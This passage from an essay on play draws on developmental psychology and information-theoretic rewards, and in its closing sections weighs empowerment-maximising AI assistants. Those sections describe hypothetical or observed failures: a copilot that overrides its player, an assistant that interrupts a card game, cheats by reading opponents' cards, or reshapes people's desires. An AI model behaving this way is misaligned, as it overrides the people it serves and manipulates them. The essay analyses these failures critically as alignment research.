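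The proposal is hard to test because almost any odd behaviour could count as trying out a new way to explore. Testing it would require a prediction about when a child should give up a rule. An agent that explored ways of exploring should eventually drop a rule that led to nothing new, just as the learning-progress agent gave up bouncing marbles. Chu and Schulz gave each child only one turn at play, so their experiments can't show whether the child who put the stickers back would eventually have tired of the spiral.

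## What is left of play when there is nothing more to learn?

A child who has walked the spiral five times probably has nothing left to learn from it. An agent rewarded for learning progress would then leave, as it left the bouncing marbles, and have no reason to come back. But people often do come back. Families play the same card game every Christmas, and a toddler whose father has just swung her round by the arms will usually want him to do it again and again. In the 1960s Corinne Hutt, the psychologist who separated exploration from play, built a toy that let her watch what children do as they run out of things to learn about it.

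### Hutt's box

Bruner and colleagues reprint Hutt's report. The toy was a red metal box on four brass legs, with a lever on top that ended in a blue wooden ball. Four counters recorded which way the child moved the lever. Hutt could cover the counters or leave them in view, and she could switch on a bell and a buzzer, each of which sounded when the lever moved in one particular direction.

Thirty nursery school children aged three to five first had two sessions in a small room with five toys, to become familiar with both. They then had six ten-minute sessions, about two days apart, with the box there as well. An observer who claimed to be finishing some work sat in the corner and noted every ten seconds what the child was doing.

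With the sounds off, the children handled the box less from session to session, even when they could see the counters. With the sounds on, they moved the lever more and more until the fifth session. Hutt then separated investigation, in which a child watches what her hands are doing to the object, from everything else the children did with the box. Even with the sounds on, investigation fell steadily and other activities took its place. Children patted the lever repeatedly, or leaned on it so that the bell rang continuously while they looked round the room. One game was to run about with a toy truck and ring the bell at each pass. Some children used the box as a seat or a bridge. Their faces were relaxed during these activities, whereas they had been intent during investigation.

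Hutt says that when children move from investigating an object to playing with it, they stop asking what it does and start asking "what can I do with this object?" She thinks children learn only incidentally while they play, and that play can interfere with learning. One boy started his game so early that he never found the box's buzzer. But children who happened on something new about the box during a game went back to investigating it.

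*Exploring a Novel Object by Preschool Children* describes two later studies with Hutt's kind of box, in which children also investigated before they played, within a single session of ten or fifteen minutes. In *Sequential Analysis of Exploration and Play*, Hughes (1978) gave sixteen preschool children a new toy and measured the uncertainty of their sequences of behaviour in bits. The children kept to a narrow set of sequences when they explored and varied them much more when they played.

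But many children never got as far as playing. Hutt and Reena Bhavnani later sorted a larger sample of 98 children by what they did with a new toy. Twenty looked at it without investigating it, 47 investigated it but did very little else with it, and only 31 went on to use it in imaginative ways. In the original experiment, play with the box was also declining by the sixth session. So Hutt found that play with a toy grows while investigation of it shrinks, but not that children go on playing with a mastered toy indefinitely. Her finding is still a problem for a learning reward, which should be running low when play is at its height.

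### A reward for each phase

Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, suggest a formal counterpart for each half of Hutt's sequence. For investigation they use predicted information gain, which is how much an agent expects its next action to change its own model of the world:

gain(a) = Σ p(o) · D(predictions after o ‖ predictions now)

Here p(o) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome *o*, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the new predictions would be from the current ones.

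Suppose a girl doesn't know whether pushing a lever rings a bell. She estimates the chance as (rings so far + 1) / (pushes so far + 2), so she starts at one half. Her first push has an expected gain of 0.082 bits. After ten pushes that all rang the bell, the next has an expected gain of about 0.004 bits, and after a hundred, about 0.00005. In Little and Sommer's simulations of mazes and other structured worlds, agents that planned ahead to maximise expected gain learned faster than agents using several older rules for exploring. They were also consistently among the best at using what they had learned to find their way or collect rewards.

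Little and Sommer propose predictive information as a model for play. It measures how much an agent's present sensations tell it about the next ones, and a robot that maximizes it keeps rolling about in a varied but regular way. A boy running laps with the truck passes the window, the door, the shelf and the box with its bell in the same order each time. These four equally common views have an entropy of 2 bits, and each view tells him exactly what comes next, so he scores 2 bits at every step, on his hundredth lap as well as his first.

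Little and Sommer suggest adding information gain to predictive information. While the toy is new, information gain leads the agent to investigate it. As the gain fades, predictive information takes over and the agent starts to play, without a separate rule for when to switch. This is an elegant way to produce Hutt's sequence, but it remains a hypothesis that Little and Sommer did not test on children.

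Hutt's results give some reasons for doubt. The visible counters changed in varied and entirely predictable ways, yet the children hardly played with the box unless it made a noise. A measure based only on bits gives no obvious reason why children would prefer a bell to a counter. It also predicts that the boy's laps will be worth as much next week as today, whereas Hutt's children were tiring of the box within an hour.

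An agent can also get predictive information without doing anything. A child watching a lighthouse sees a varied and predictable sequence, and so does a child watching someone else bounce a ball. Hutt quotes the anthropologist Margaret Mead as saying that for a child bouncing a ball, "stopping the action is the deprivation, not taking the ball away." If Mead is right, the child wants to be the one bouncing it.

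### Absorbed in this round

Melnikoff and colleagues offer a measure that does depend on the player's own actions, and it is probably the best formal answer to the problem of replay. In their theory, flow, or absorption, depends on the mutual information between a player's means, M, and her ends, E:

I(M;E) = H(E) − H(E | M)

M is something the player brings about, such as hitting or missing a target, and E is the result she is playing for. The measure is high when she can't predict the result but knows it as soon as she has made her attempt.

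Most of the experiments used a game in which a grey tile appears on a screen and the player tries to press a key before it vanishes. A hit usually leads to a jackpot of a few cents, and a miss usually doesn't. The researchers varied both how often players hit the tile and how much a hit improved their chances:

| Chance of a hit | Jackpot after a hit | Jackpot after a miss | I(M;E) |
|---|---|---|---|
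| 50% | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 0.72 bits |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |

In two experiments, with 365 and 249 people, players rated a game as more immersive and engaging the higher it scored on this measure. Expected winnings didn't explain the result. In the second experiment, people who had played two versions tended to choose the one that scored higher on the measure when asked which they would rather play again. Their enjoyment ratings also rose with the measure, but by too little to rule out chance.

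In a third experiment, a miss cost nothing in one version, two cents in another, and two cents half the time in the last. The uncertain penalty raises the mutual information from 1 bit to 1.5 bits, because the attempt now determines which of three results the player gets. People found this version the most absorbing, although the version with no penalty paid better. In a fourth experiment, some people only watched the game, and the mutual information made no difference to how absorbed they felt. Mead's remark would lead us to expect this result, and predictive information can't explain it.

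The last experiment compared two very old games. Against an opponent who chooses at random, Rock, Paper, Scissors has three equally likely results, or 1.58 bits, while Odds and Evens has two, or 1 bit. The 397 participants found Rock, Paper, Scissors more absorbing and more enjoyable.

Empowerment is also a mutual information, but it concerns the states a player could reach. I(M;E) uses the hits and misses that players actually expect, and only their effect on the result of the current round. After a round of Rock, Paper, Scissors, a player has the same options as before. She hasn't moved, built anything or opened a door, yet the fiftieth round can absorb her as much as the first.

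This helps explain why two well-matched tennis players can meet every week for thirty years. It explains much less about a routine that can't go wrong. If a player hits the tile every time and always wins, H(E) is zero and so is the measure. Piaget's daughter could swing the objects over her cot whenever she liked, so on this account she should have been bored. One could say that she was trying to make them swing in a certain way, which she might fail to do, but a baby can't tell us whether she sees it that way. Melnikoff and colleagues acknowledge that M and E depend on how the player sees her activity, and that this makes the theory hard to apply where several descriptions would fit.

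The measure doesn't distinguish play from other absorbing activities, either. Melnikoff and colleagues use slot machines as an example of high mutual information, since the player doesn't know what she will win until the symbols stop, and then knows at once. Slot machines absorb people, but a gambler who can't leave the machine isn't free in the way Huizinga's player is.

### Using a skill and gaining one

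Piaget thought that his daughter enjoyed exercising an ability she already had. Psychologists have a theory that ought to cover this. Self-determination theory, one of the most influential accounts of intrinsic motivation, holds that people have a basic need for competence. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, start from an earlier analysis of the theory's texts, which found that "competence" has four meanings there. They then look for a reward from reinforcement learning that fits each one:

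| Sense of competence | What the person notices | An example with marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Her action has an effect | A marble she knocked by accident rolls away |
| Skill use | She has a chance to use a skill, or is using it | She tosses marbles into the cup |
| Task performance | She is doing well at something that takes skill | Eight of her ten tosses go in |
| Capacity growth | Her skills are getting better or more numerous | Last week only three went in |

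The verbal theory distinguishes using a skill from gaining one, but the formulas only partly preserve this distinction. Lintunen and colleagues find that learning progress fits capacity growth, as expected, but also fits one sense of task performance and one sense of skill use, because engineers use it to decide which skill an agent should exercise next. An agent built this way uses its skills only where its performance is changing.

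Another formula does keep them apart. It comes from a system called DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which rewards an agent when its situation shows which of its skills it is using:

r = log q(g | s)

Here q(g | s) is the probability that an observer inside the program, given only the state *s*, assigns to the skill *g* that the agent is using. Suppose an agent can roll, stack, spin or toss marbles. If the marbles are obviously in a stack, the probability is 1 and the reward is 0, the highest possible. If the scene gives no clue, the probability is one in four and the reward is −2 bits. Once the observer can easily tell the four skills apart, the agent gets the full reward every time it uses one, however long ago it learned it.

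DIAYN would therefore keep rewarding a baby for swinging the objects over her cot. But it would do so because an observer could tell swinging from her other skills, which is a strange reason for her to enjoy it. The program also picks its skills at random with equal probability, whereas children repeat their favourites. Lintunen and colleagues offer these formulas as starting points and call for tests on people.

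### Is there always a little left to learn?

A defender of learning rewards can reply that nobody ever finishes learning, so replay after mastery is only slow learning. Even after a hundred pushes, the girl at Hutt's box can expect to learn a tiny amount from the next one, and most activities offer far more to learn than a lever. No two throws of a ball are quite alike, for example. Children also forget, and they have to keep adjusting their aim as they grow.

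The premise is true, so it is hard to refute the reply by looking for a game with nothing left to learn. But an agent that seeks learning has to compare how much it could learn from different activities. The expected gain from pushing a second lever that the girl has never touched would be about 1,500 times as large as the gain from pushing the old one again. If both levers are in front of her and she keeps pushing the old one, she can't be doing it for the little she still has to learn from it.

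An experimenter could test this by letting children use a toy until neither their predictions nor their skill had improved for several days, then putting a second toy beside it that they liked equally at first sight but could still get much better at. If learning drives play, most children should move to the second toy. It would be strong evidence against the theory if many of them kept going back to the first toy and the time they spent on it was unrelated to any small improvements they were still making. If forgetting explains repetition, the wish to repeat something should be weakest straight after doing it and grow as the memory fades, but a toddler who wants another swing wants it immediately.

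The existing evidence doesn't settle the matter. In *The Effects of Toy Novelty and Social Interaction on the Exploratory Behavior* (1975), preschool children had a large new toy and some familiar ones, and played less with the familiar ones over three sessions, though the study doesn't show that they had learned all they could from them. In the tile game, by contrast, players had very little to learn, because they knew the odds from the instructions and the program decided in advance whether each tile would vanish too fast for almost anyone to hit. They were still more absorbed when the mutual information was higher. They may have believed that they were improving, just as people look for patterns in an opponent who plays Rock, Paper, Scissors at random. That would fit a theory on which people seek the *feeling* of learning, but not one on which the reward is calculated from real improvement.

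Melnikoff and colleagues speculate that flow exists because it steers people towards actions whose effects are worth learning. If so, learning may explain why people can experience flow without explaining why they play a particular game at a given time.

### Knowing that it is only a box

Even a complete theory of replay would not cover pretence, such as the girl's game of driving a shoebox as a car. She knows that it is a box, and children as young as three keep quite precise track of what is pretend. In a conversation that Bruner and colleagues take from the psycholinguist Catherine Garvey, one child sits down on a three-legged stool and says they need the potty. When the other asks, "Really?", the first grins and explains that it is pretend. Pretence can also govern what children do. Vygotsky reported that young children readily left their favourite sweets uneaten when the sweets were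 "poison" in a game.

A reward for learning gives an agent no reason to entertain an idea it knows is false. If the agent adds "this box is a car" to the model it uses for prediction, it will expect doors and an engine, its errors will rise, and its learning progress will be negative. If it keeps the idea out of the model, the idea has no effect on the reward. An agent rewarded for large errors could get more reward from the idea, but it would have to believe that the box was a car.

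Option-counting measures don't explain pretend play any better. A programmer could list "car" and "boat" among the states of the box, but a child can call a box anything she has a word for. She would have roughly the same enormous number of pretend options in any room, even before she started pretending, so the measure wouldn't explain why she starts.

Some developmental psychologists, including Alison Gopnik, have tried to describe pretence with causal models. The child stipulates that the box is a car, much as an experimenter sets a variable, then leaves the rest of her knowledge unchanged and works out what follows. If the car has run out of petrol, it has to stop. This explains well how she can reason carefully from a premise she doesn't believe and keep the game separate from her real model of the box. It doesn't by itself explain why she wants to explore this false premise rather than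 any other. Make-believe can also appear without anyone supplying a reward for it, as it did when an island agent stood in for the hour hand of a clock.

A defender of learning rewards might say that children pretend for practice. Pretending exercises the ability to think about what isn't so, which is useful for planning, and a child could be rewarded as she gets better at it. However, Lillard and colleagues reviewed the research in 2013 and found little evidence that pretend play improves language, self-control or social skills.

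Hutt and Bhavnani's follow-up is more encouraging, although it concerns inventive play in general. Four years after the children first encountered the new toy, 48 of them took a test of original thinking. Among the boys who had investigated the toy, those who had played more creatively tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation for girls was 0.37, which could have been due to chance. Play may not explain either correlation, since children who are inventive at four may still be inventive at eight however they play.

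### Keeping a partner in the game

Much play needs a partner who also wants to play. Bruner and colleagues describe Stephen Miller's analysis of films of young baboons. A baboon that wanted a play fight signalled it with an open-mouthed face and loose, exaggerated movements. The two wrestled like clowns if the other baboon saw the signal, but fought a real and skilful fight if it missed it. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson summed up such signals as "this is play". Both animals have to accept that message, and either can end the game by walking off.

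Playing with others has some measurable effects. In the 1975 study, children who played with another child of the same sex spent longer on the new toy than children who played alone, and learned more about it, including that it had a hidden buzzer. There is little evidence for the larger claim that play fighting makes groups friendlier. Researchers studying wallabies, rats, meerkats and monkeys found no link between how much the young animals played and how peaceful or close-knit they later were.

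The measures described so far don't distinguish a playmate from the rest of the surroundings. A curious agent would choose a playmate who behaves in new ways that it can learn to predict, and an empowerment agent would choose one it can influence. Plasticity, which measures how far the surroundings influence the agent, comes closer to what a child wants from a playmate, but a child being pushed around by a bully would also score high on it.

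A more careful model would include the playmate's decision to stay. Suppose a girl is wrestling with her younger brother, who quits half the time after losing a round but only one time in ten after winning. If she wins every round, the game will last two rounds on average. If she lets him win half of them, picked at random, it will last 3.3. An agent that wanted more rounds and looked far enough ahead would therefore lose some rounds on purpose, without any special rule for fairness. Some games have a similar balance built in. In *taketak*, which the Tangu people of New Guinea play, the players aim to finish equal.

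This explains why a stronger player holds back, which is a gain for the formal approach. But her brother's enjoyment matters in the calculation only because it keeps him there. If she could lock the door, the game would go on for as long as she liked, and she could win every round. Most people would say that she was no longer playing *with* him. For a formula to make the same distinction, a programmer would have to add a term for whether he still wants to play, because no measure of novelty, learning or control contains one.

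## Would an assistant that protects a person's options protect their play?

An AI assistant usually has to guess what a person wants before it can help her, and it may guess wrong. Some researchers would have it skip the guess and maximise her empowerment, so that she can do more of whatever she turns out to want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, were apparently the first to try this successfully with real people. Their assistant's reward is

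R = R_general + c · E_person

The first term covers things any machine should do, such as avoiding collisions. The second is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight c. If heavy objects block a hallway, this assistant should clear a path and let the person walk, whereas another robot might pick her up and carry her.

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated person walled in by four blocks. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. It succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person then took 4.8 steps on average to reach the goal. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates also succeeded every time when the true goal was one of them, and the person took only 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal wasn't one of the candidates, the success rate fell to 55%. Sometimes this assistant put a block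 on the true goal, and the person stood beside it until time ran out.

Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a small spacecraft between two flags, with a computer copilot that had no information about where the flags were. They landed 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one whose reward included a rough stand-in for empowerment. But when the researchers set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Afterwards, the researchers asked the players about control, help and performance, but not about whether the game was more fun.

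### Help that stops at the decisions

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that maximises effective empowerment, the control a person actually uses, because options are of little use to someone who can't take advantage of them. They tested it with simulated people in grids with up to ten blocks and in Overcooked, a video game about sharing a kitchen. In one cramped kitchen, the simulated person and the assistant together scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used the earlier method of Du and colleagues.

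They also prove a link between this quantity and what people want. Let E be a person's effective empowerment, J the reward she gets on average over everything she might want, and β how reliably she picks the better action. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

√E ≤ (β / e) · J

so a high E guarantees at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that her possible wishes cover all states of the world evenly, and that she can eventually reach any of them. A wish to spend Thursday evening at cards counts for no more than any other wish she might conceivably have.

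Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant for computer programmers. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. A language model estimates the probability of each next piece of text, and the assistant trains on the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the assistant learns to write the first three, whose combined probability is 0.77, and leave the fourth to the programmer, because including it would lower the combined probability to 0.23. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted from it.

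The method treats predictable actions as chores, which is sensible for routine code, but play is full of predictable actions too. Once the girl with the marbles has laid six blue ones in a row, anyone can guess that the seventh will be blue, and a robot assistant following this rule would lay it for her.

### From explaining play to looking after it

Yiu and colleagues use empowerment to explain how children learn about causes. Jacob Cannell recommends it as a goal for AI in an online forum essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He argues that our drives for knowledge, status and even fun largely derive from empowerment, and he calls video games "empowerment superstimuli". He concludes that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of what people value, because it can empower them instead.

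The conclusion doesn't follow, even if he is right about the drives. Wanting to know who the murderer is keeps a person reading a detective novel, and a model based only on that drive might predict her reading very well. But an assistant that maximised that knowledge would tell her the name as soon as she opened the book. Similarly, an assistant that maximised a new Little Alchemy player's options would give her all 720 elements at the start, leaving her nothing to discover. Rewarding the assistant for empowerment gain wouldn't help, because going from four elements to 720 is the largest gain the game allows.

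One reader who agreed with nearly all of Cannell's essay had a related reservation. They would rather barely win a video game under an absurd handicap than win easily with a power-up that makes the player invincible. This preference fits Suits's account of games, in which players voluntarily take on unnecessary obstacles.

A drive also competes with the player's other motives. She may want more options, but she is also tired, fond of her friends and halfway through a hand of cards. An assistant that maximises a single score has nothing to weigh against that score.

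A score that doesn't explain play could still protect it, just as a smoke alarm makes cooks safer without any theory of why people cook. Whether it does depends on what an assistant would do to raise the score.

### An evening of cards

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman playing cards with friends can reach 4 outcomes in the next hour, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. If her assistant interrupts the game to enrol her in a course, she can reach 16 outcomes, or 4 bits, so an assistant that maximises her empowerment will interrupt.

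Now suppose the game teaches her a skill, such as remembering which cards have gone, that raises the number of outcomes available to her from 4 to 8. Once she has mastered the skill, she has those 8 outcomes whether she plays or not.

| Situation | If she plays | If she does something else | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course has places, game teaches nothing | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | Course: 16 outcomes, 4 bits | Course |
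| Course has places, game teaches the skill | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | Course: 16 outcomes, 4 bits | Course |
| Course is full, game teaches the skill | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | Television: 4 outcomes, 2 bits | Cards |
| Course is full, she has mastered the skill | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | Television: 8 outcomes, 3 bits | Neither |
| Course is full, she has mastered the skill, and a video would teach her to change a fuse | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | Video: 9 outcomes, 3.17 bits | Video |

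The assistant has a reason to leave her at the table only while she is learning from the game and nothing better is available. Once she stops learning, a video about fuses is reason enough to interrupt her, though many card players would say she had just become good enough to enjoy the game.

### Looking further ahead

An hour is a short time over which to judge an evening of cards. Suppose the course's certificate expires after four weeks, ending its benefits, while the card skill lasts for good. If the assistant adds up the extra bits week by week, the course provides 2 bits a week for four weeks, or 8 in all. The game provides 1 bit a week, so its total passes the course's after eight weeks. An assistant that looks twenty weeks ahead would leave her alone until she had learned the skill.

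A narrow count would miss other benefits of the game. Her friends may one day help her move house or find a job. Cannell similarly argues that someone who spends money on an evening with friends has mostly exchanged one kind of empowerment for another. Playing cards next Thursday is also an outcome in itself, and an assistant that counted it would have a reason to keep her Thursdays free and replace the missing jack of clubs.

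The case is even stronger for children. Nobody knows which abilities a five-year-old will need, so adults can't design exercises for all of them, and play may teach some that no adult would have thought of. An assistant that plans over a long horizon and recognizes how little it can predict would let a child play a great deal.

But this protects play only while nothing else teaches the skill faster. If the game takes five Thursdays to teach it and a memory drill takes one, the drill gives her the extra bit four weeks sooner, so it scores 4 bits more. The assistant would then give her the drill, which is the kind of mechanical exercise that Huizinga contrasted with play.

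The case for play also weakens with age because, as Cannell notes, a person's empowerment falls to zero as death approaches. A woman of eighty-five has few years left to use a new skill, so an assistant that values cards for the skill has less reason to let her play than if she were thirty, which seems backwards. Once a player of any age has mastered the skill, a longer horizon gives the assistant no more reason to let them play, because another evening of practice adds 0 bits in every future week.

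Counting the game as an option doesn't solve this problem, because the assistant would still protect only her chance to play. It could replace the jack of clubs, keep every Thursday free, and then find her something more useful to do each Thursday, as long as she could have played instead.

### Spending what you have saved

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises the same problem on a much larger scale. People want power partly for things like fun, beauty and friendship. An AI that maximised their power would not want them to "cash in" that power for any of these, or even to *want* to, so it could have a reason to change their desires. Byrnes accepts that fun often goes along with empowerment, but expects a powerful optimiser to find the cases where the two conflict and choose empowerment.

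In a comment on Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner compares the argument to Schmidhuber's theory of fun as compression. Music is compressible, but an AI that cared only about compression would not produce music, because other things would serve its purpose better. In the same way, fun can increase a person's options even if an AI trying to increase them would choose something else.

Cannell anticipated this kind of objection. In his essay, he asks whether the AI would try to make people less interested in socialising, video games and fun in general, and answers "Yes and no." He writes that much of fun seems related to empowerment, so it isn't clear that fun is a mistake, "especially in moderation". He also expects a very capable AI to find it easier to do most of the hard work itself than to turn people into better workers. That might give people more free time, but the AI would still judge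 how much leisure is moderate by what it contributes to their power.

Zhao, another commenter, thinks people often want to commit themselves to something even though it reduces their options, such as a tourist who goes down in a submarine. He cites the hovering copilot in Lunar Lander as evidence that an AI might stop them. Cannell replies that the game is too short to be a fair test. A real spacecraft would run out of fuel, so an AI that looked years ahead would land it to keep the pilot alive. Cannell is probably right about the spacecraft, because landing leads to many further options, but his argument may not apply to a hand of cards, which usually just leads to another hand.

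Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. The researchers don't want assistants to discourage people from having children. Playing a card game lowers a person's empowerment score far less than having a child does, but a designer is also much less likely to make an exception for it.

### Counting what she would choose

The most natural fix is to count goals instead of outcomes. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can give her broad influence over things irrelevant to all her possible goals, and reject an arrangement that would let her achieve every one of them. For example, a lamp with 1,024 settings gives the card player 10 bits of control, even if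 she doesn't care about the lighting. In random simulated worlds, empowerment and a goal-based measure were correlated but often gave different situations the highest score.

That goal-based measure comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, who had an earlier version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). For each goal *g* a person might have, they estimate C(g), roughly the chance that she would achieve it if she tried. Her power is

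I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more. They suggest a value of 2. They derive the formula from a list of principles and work out what an assistant using it would do in simple situations, but haven't tested it on people. It would avoid overwhelming her with choices, for instance, because people choose badly from very long menus.

It might also help her cheat. If four equally good players sit down to cards, each has a one in four chance of winning, which adds 1/16 to the sum. Suppose her other goals add 3, giving her 1.61 bits. If the assistant reads her opponents' cards and tells her what to play, so that she is certain to win, her score rises to 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham do protect people with little power, by combining the scores of everyone affected:

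P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

A larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has least. But if all four players start with the same score and ξ is 1, fixing the game still raises P from −0.39 to −0.32. This is because P gives more weight to one certain win than to four uncertain ones, although nobody would want to play if they knew who would win.

The assistant would still cheat if "winning without help" were added to her list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow such a goal, because they let goals depend on how events unfold as well as on how they end. But the list would still contain "winning by any means". Cheating would take 1/16 off the sum for winning without help and add 15/16 for winning by any means.

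The assistant will stop only if it gives more weight to the goals she would actually choose. Heitzig and Potham suggest something like this as a middle way between empowering people and guessing what they want. With weights of 99% on winning without help and 1% on winning by any means, an honest game contributes about 0.06 to the sum and a fixed one 0.01. But the assistant then has to guess her goals again, which the approach was meant to avoid. If its guesses leave out playing cards for fun, it may fail her as the goal-guessing assistant failed the person walled in by blocks.

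### Counting what she does

Effective empowerment, or the related reward for occupancy, would at least give an assistant a reason to care whether she uses her options. The card she picks affects what happens next in the game, so the assistant would get some reward every week she plays, even after she has mastered the game, but none for offering courses she never takes.

However, these measures reward variety. Her choice of activity has an entropy of 2 bits if she divides her Thursdays equally among cards, swimming, pottery and the cinema, and zero if she always plays cards. An assistant that maximised this quantity would try to break up a card game that four friends have kept going for years. It would also have no reason to protect a game of pure chance such as Snakes and Ladders.

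### Limits and deadlines

Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could use their measure as a constraint instead of maximising it, so that the assistant pursues some other aim but never lets people's power fall below its starting level. With a floor of 2 bits, the assistant would have no reason to interrupt the card game for a course worth 4 bits, but it would object if the player was about to bet her house. This seems to me only a partial solution, because the floor treats a reckless bet and a decision to have a child alike when both can reduce a person's options for years.

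Cannell proposes giving the AI's goal a deadline. If the goal is to maximise people's power in 2048, how they spend that power in 2049 doesn't affect it. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid his objection. The assistant could count the card player's options at seven o'clock on Thursday and ignore what she did with them afterwards. This works for an adult with a regular evening off, though it gives the assistant a reason to fill every hour before seven with training. It works less well for a small child, who may start playing at any moment.

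Cannell would also let the AI learn what people want in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term. He thinks short-term wishes are much easier to model. That may be true of a wish for dinner, but it is less obviously true of play, because a child may not know what she wants until she has started.

### Letting her decide

The assistant could leave the decision to her. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would partly do this. It would sometimes ask her to confirm an instruction, in case she had given it by mistake, but would eventually obey. If she makes a mistake one time in ten and doesn't mind waiting, then under their formula it would ask once.

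Deferring to the person protects play better than any of the scores, because she doesn't have to show that the game is good for anything. But it also protects things that merely resemble play, such as a gambler's choice to stay at a slot machine. People also don't always approve of what is good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Severe cases were rare, but an assistant that learned from approval alone could make its users more dependent on it.

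The study suggests that assistants might occasionally check in with people and help them reflect. That would let a gambler reconsider without forcing a card player to justify every hand. But a question can spoil a game, just as an advertisement for a course can. Ellis and colleagues designed their coding assistant to work without asking questions, partly because questions can interrupt a programmer's flow. The card player's assistant could wait until Friday to check in.
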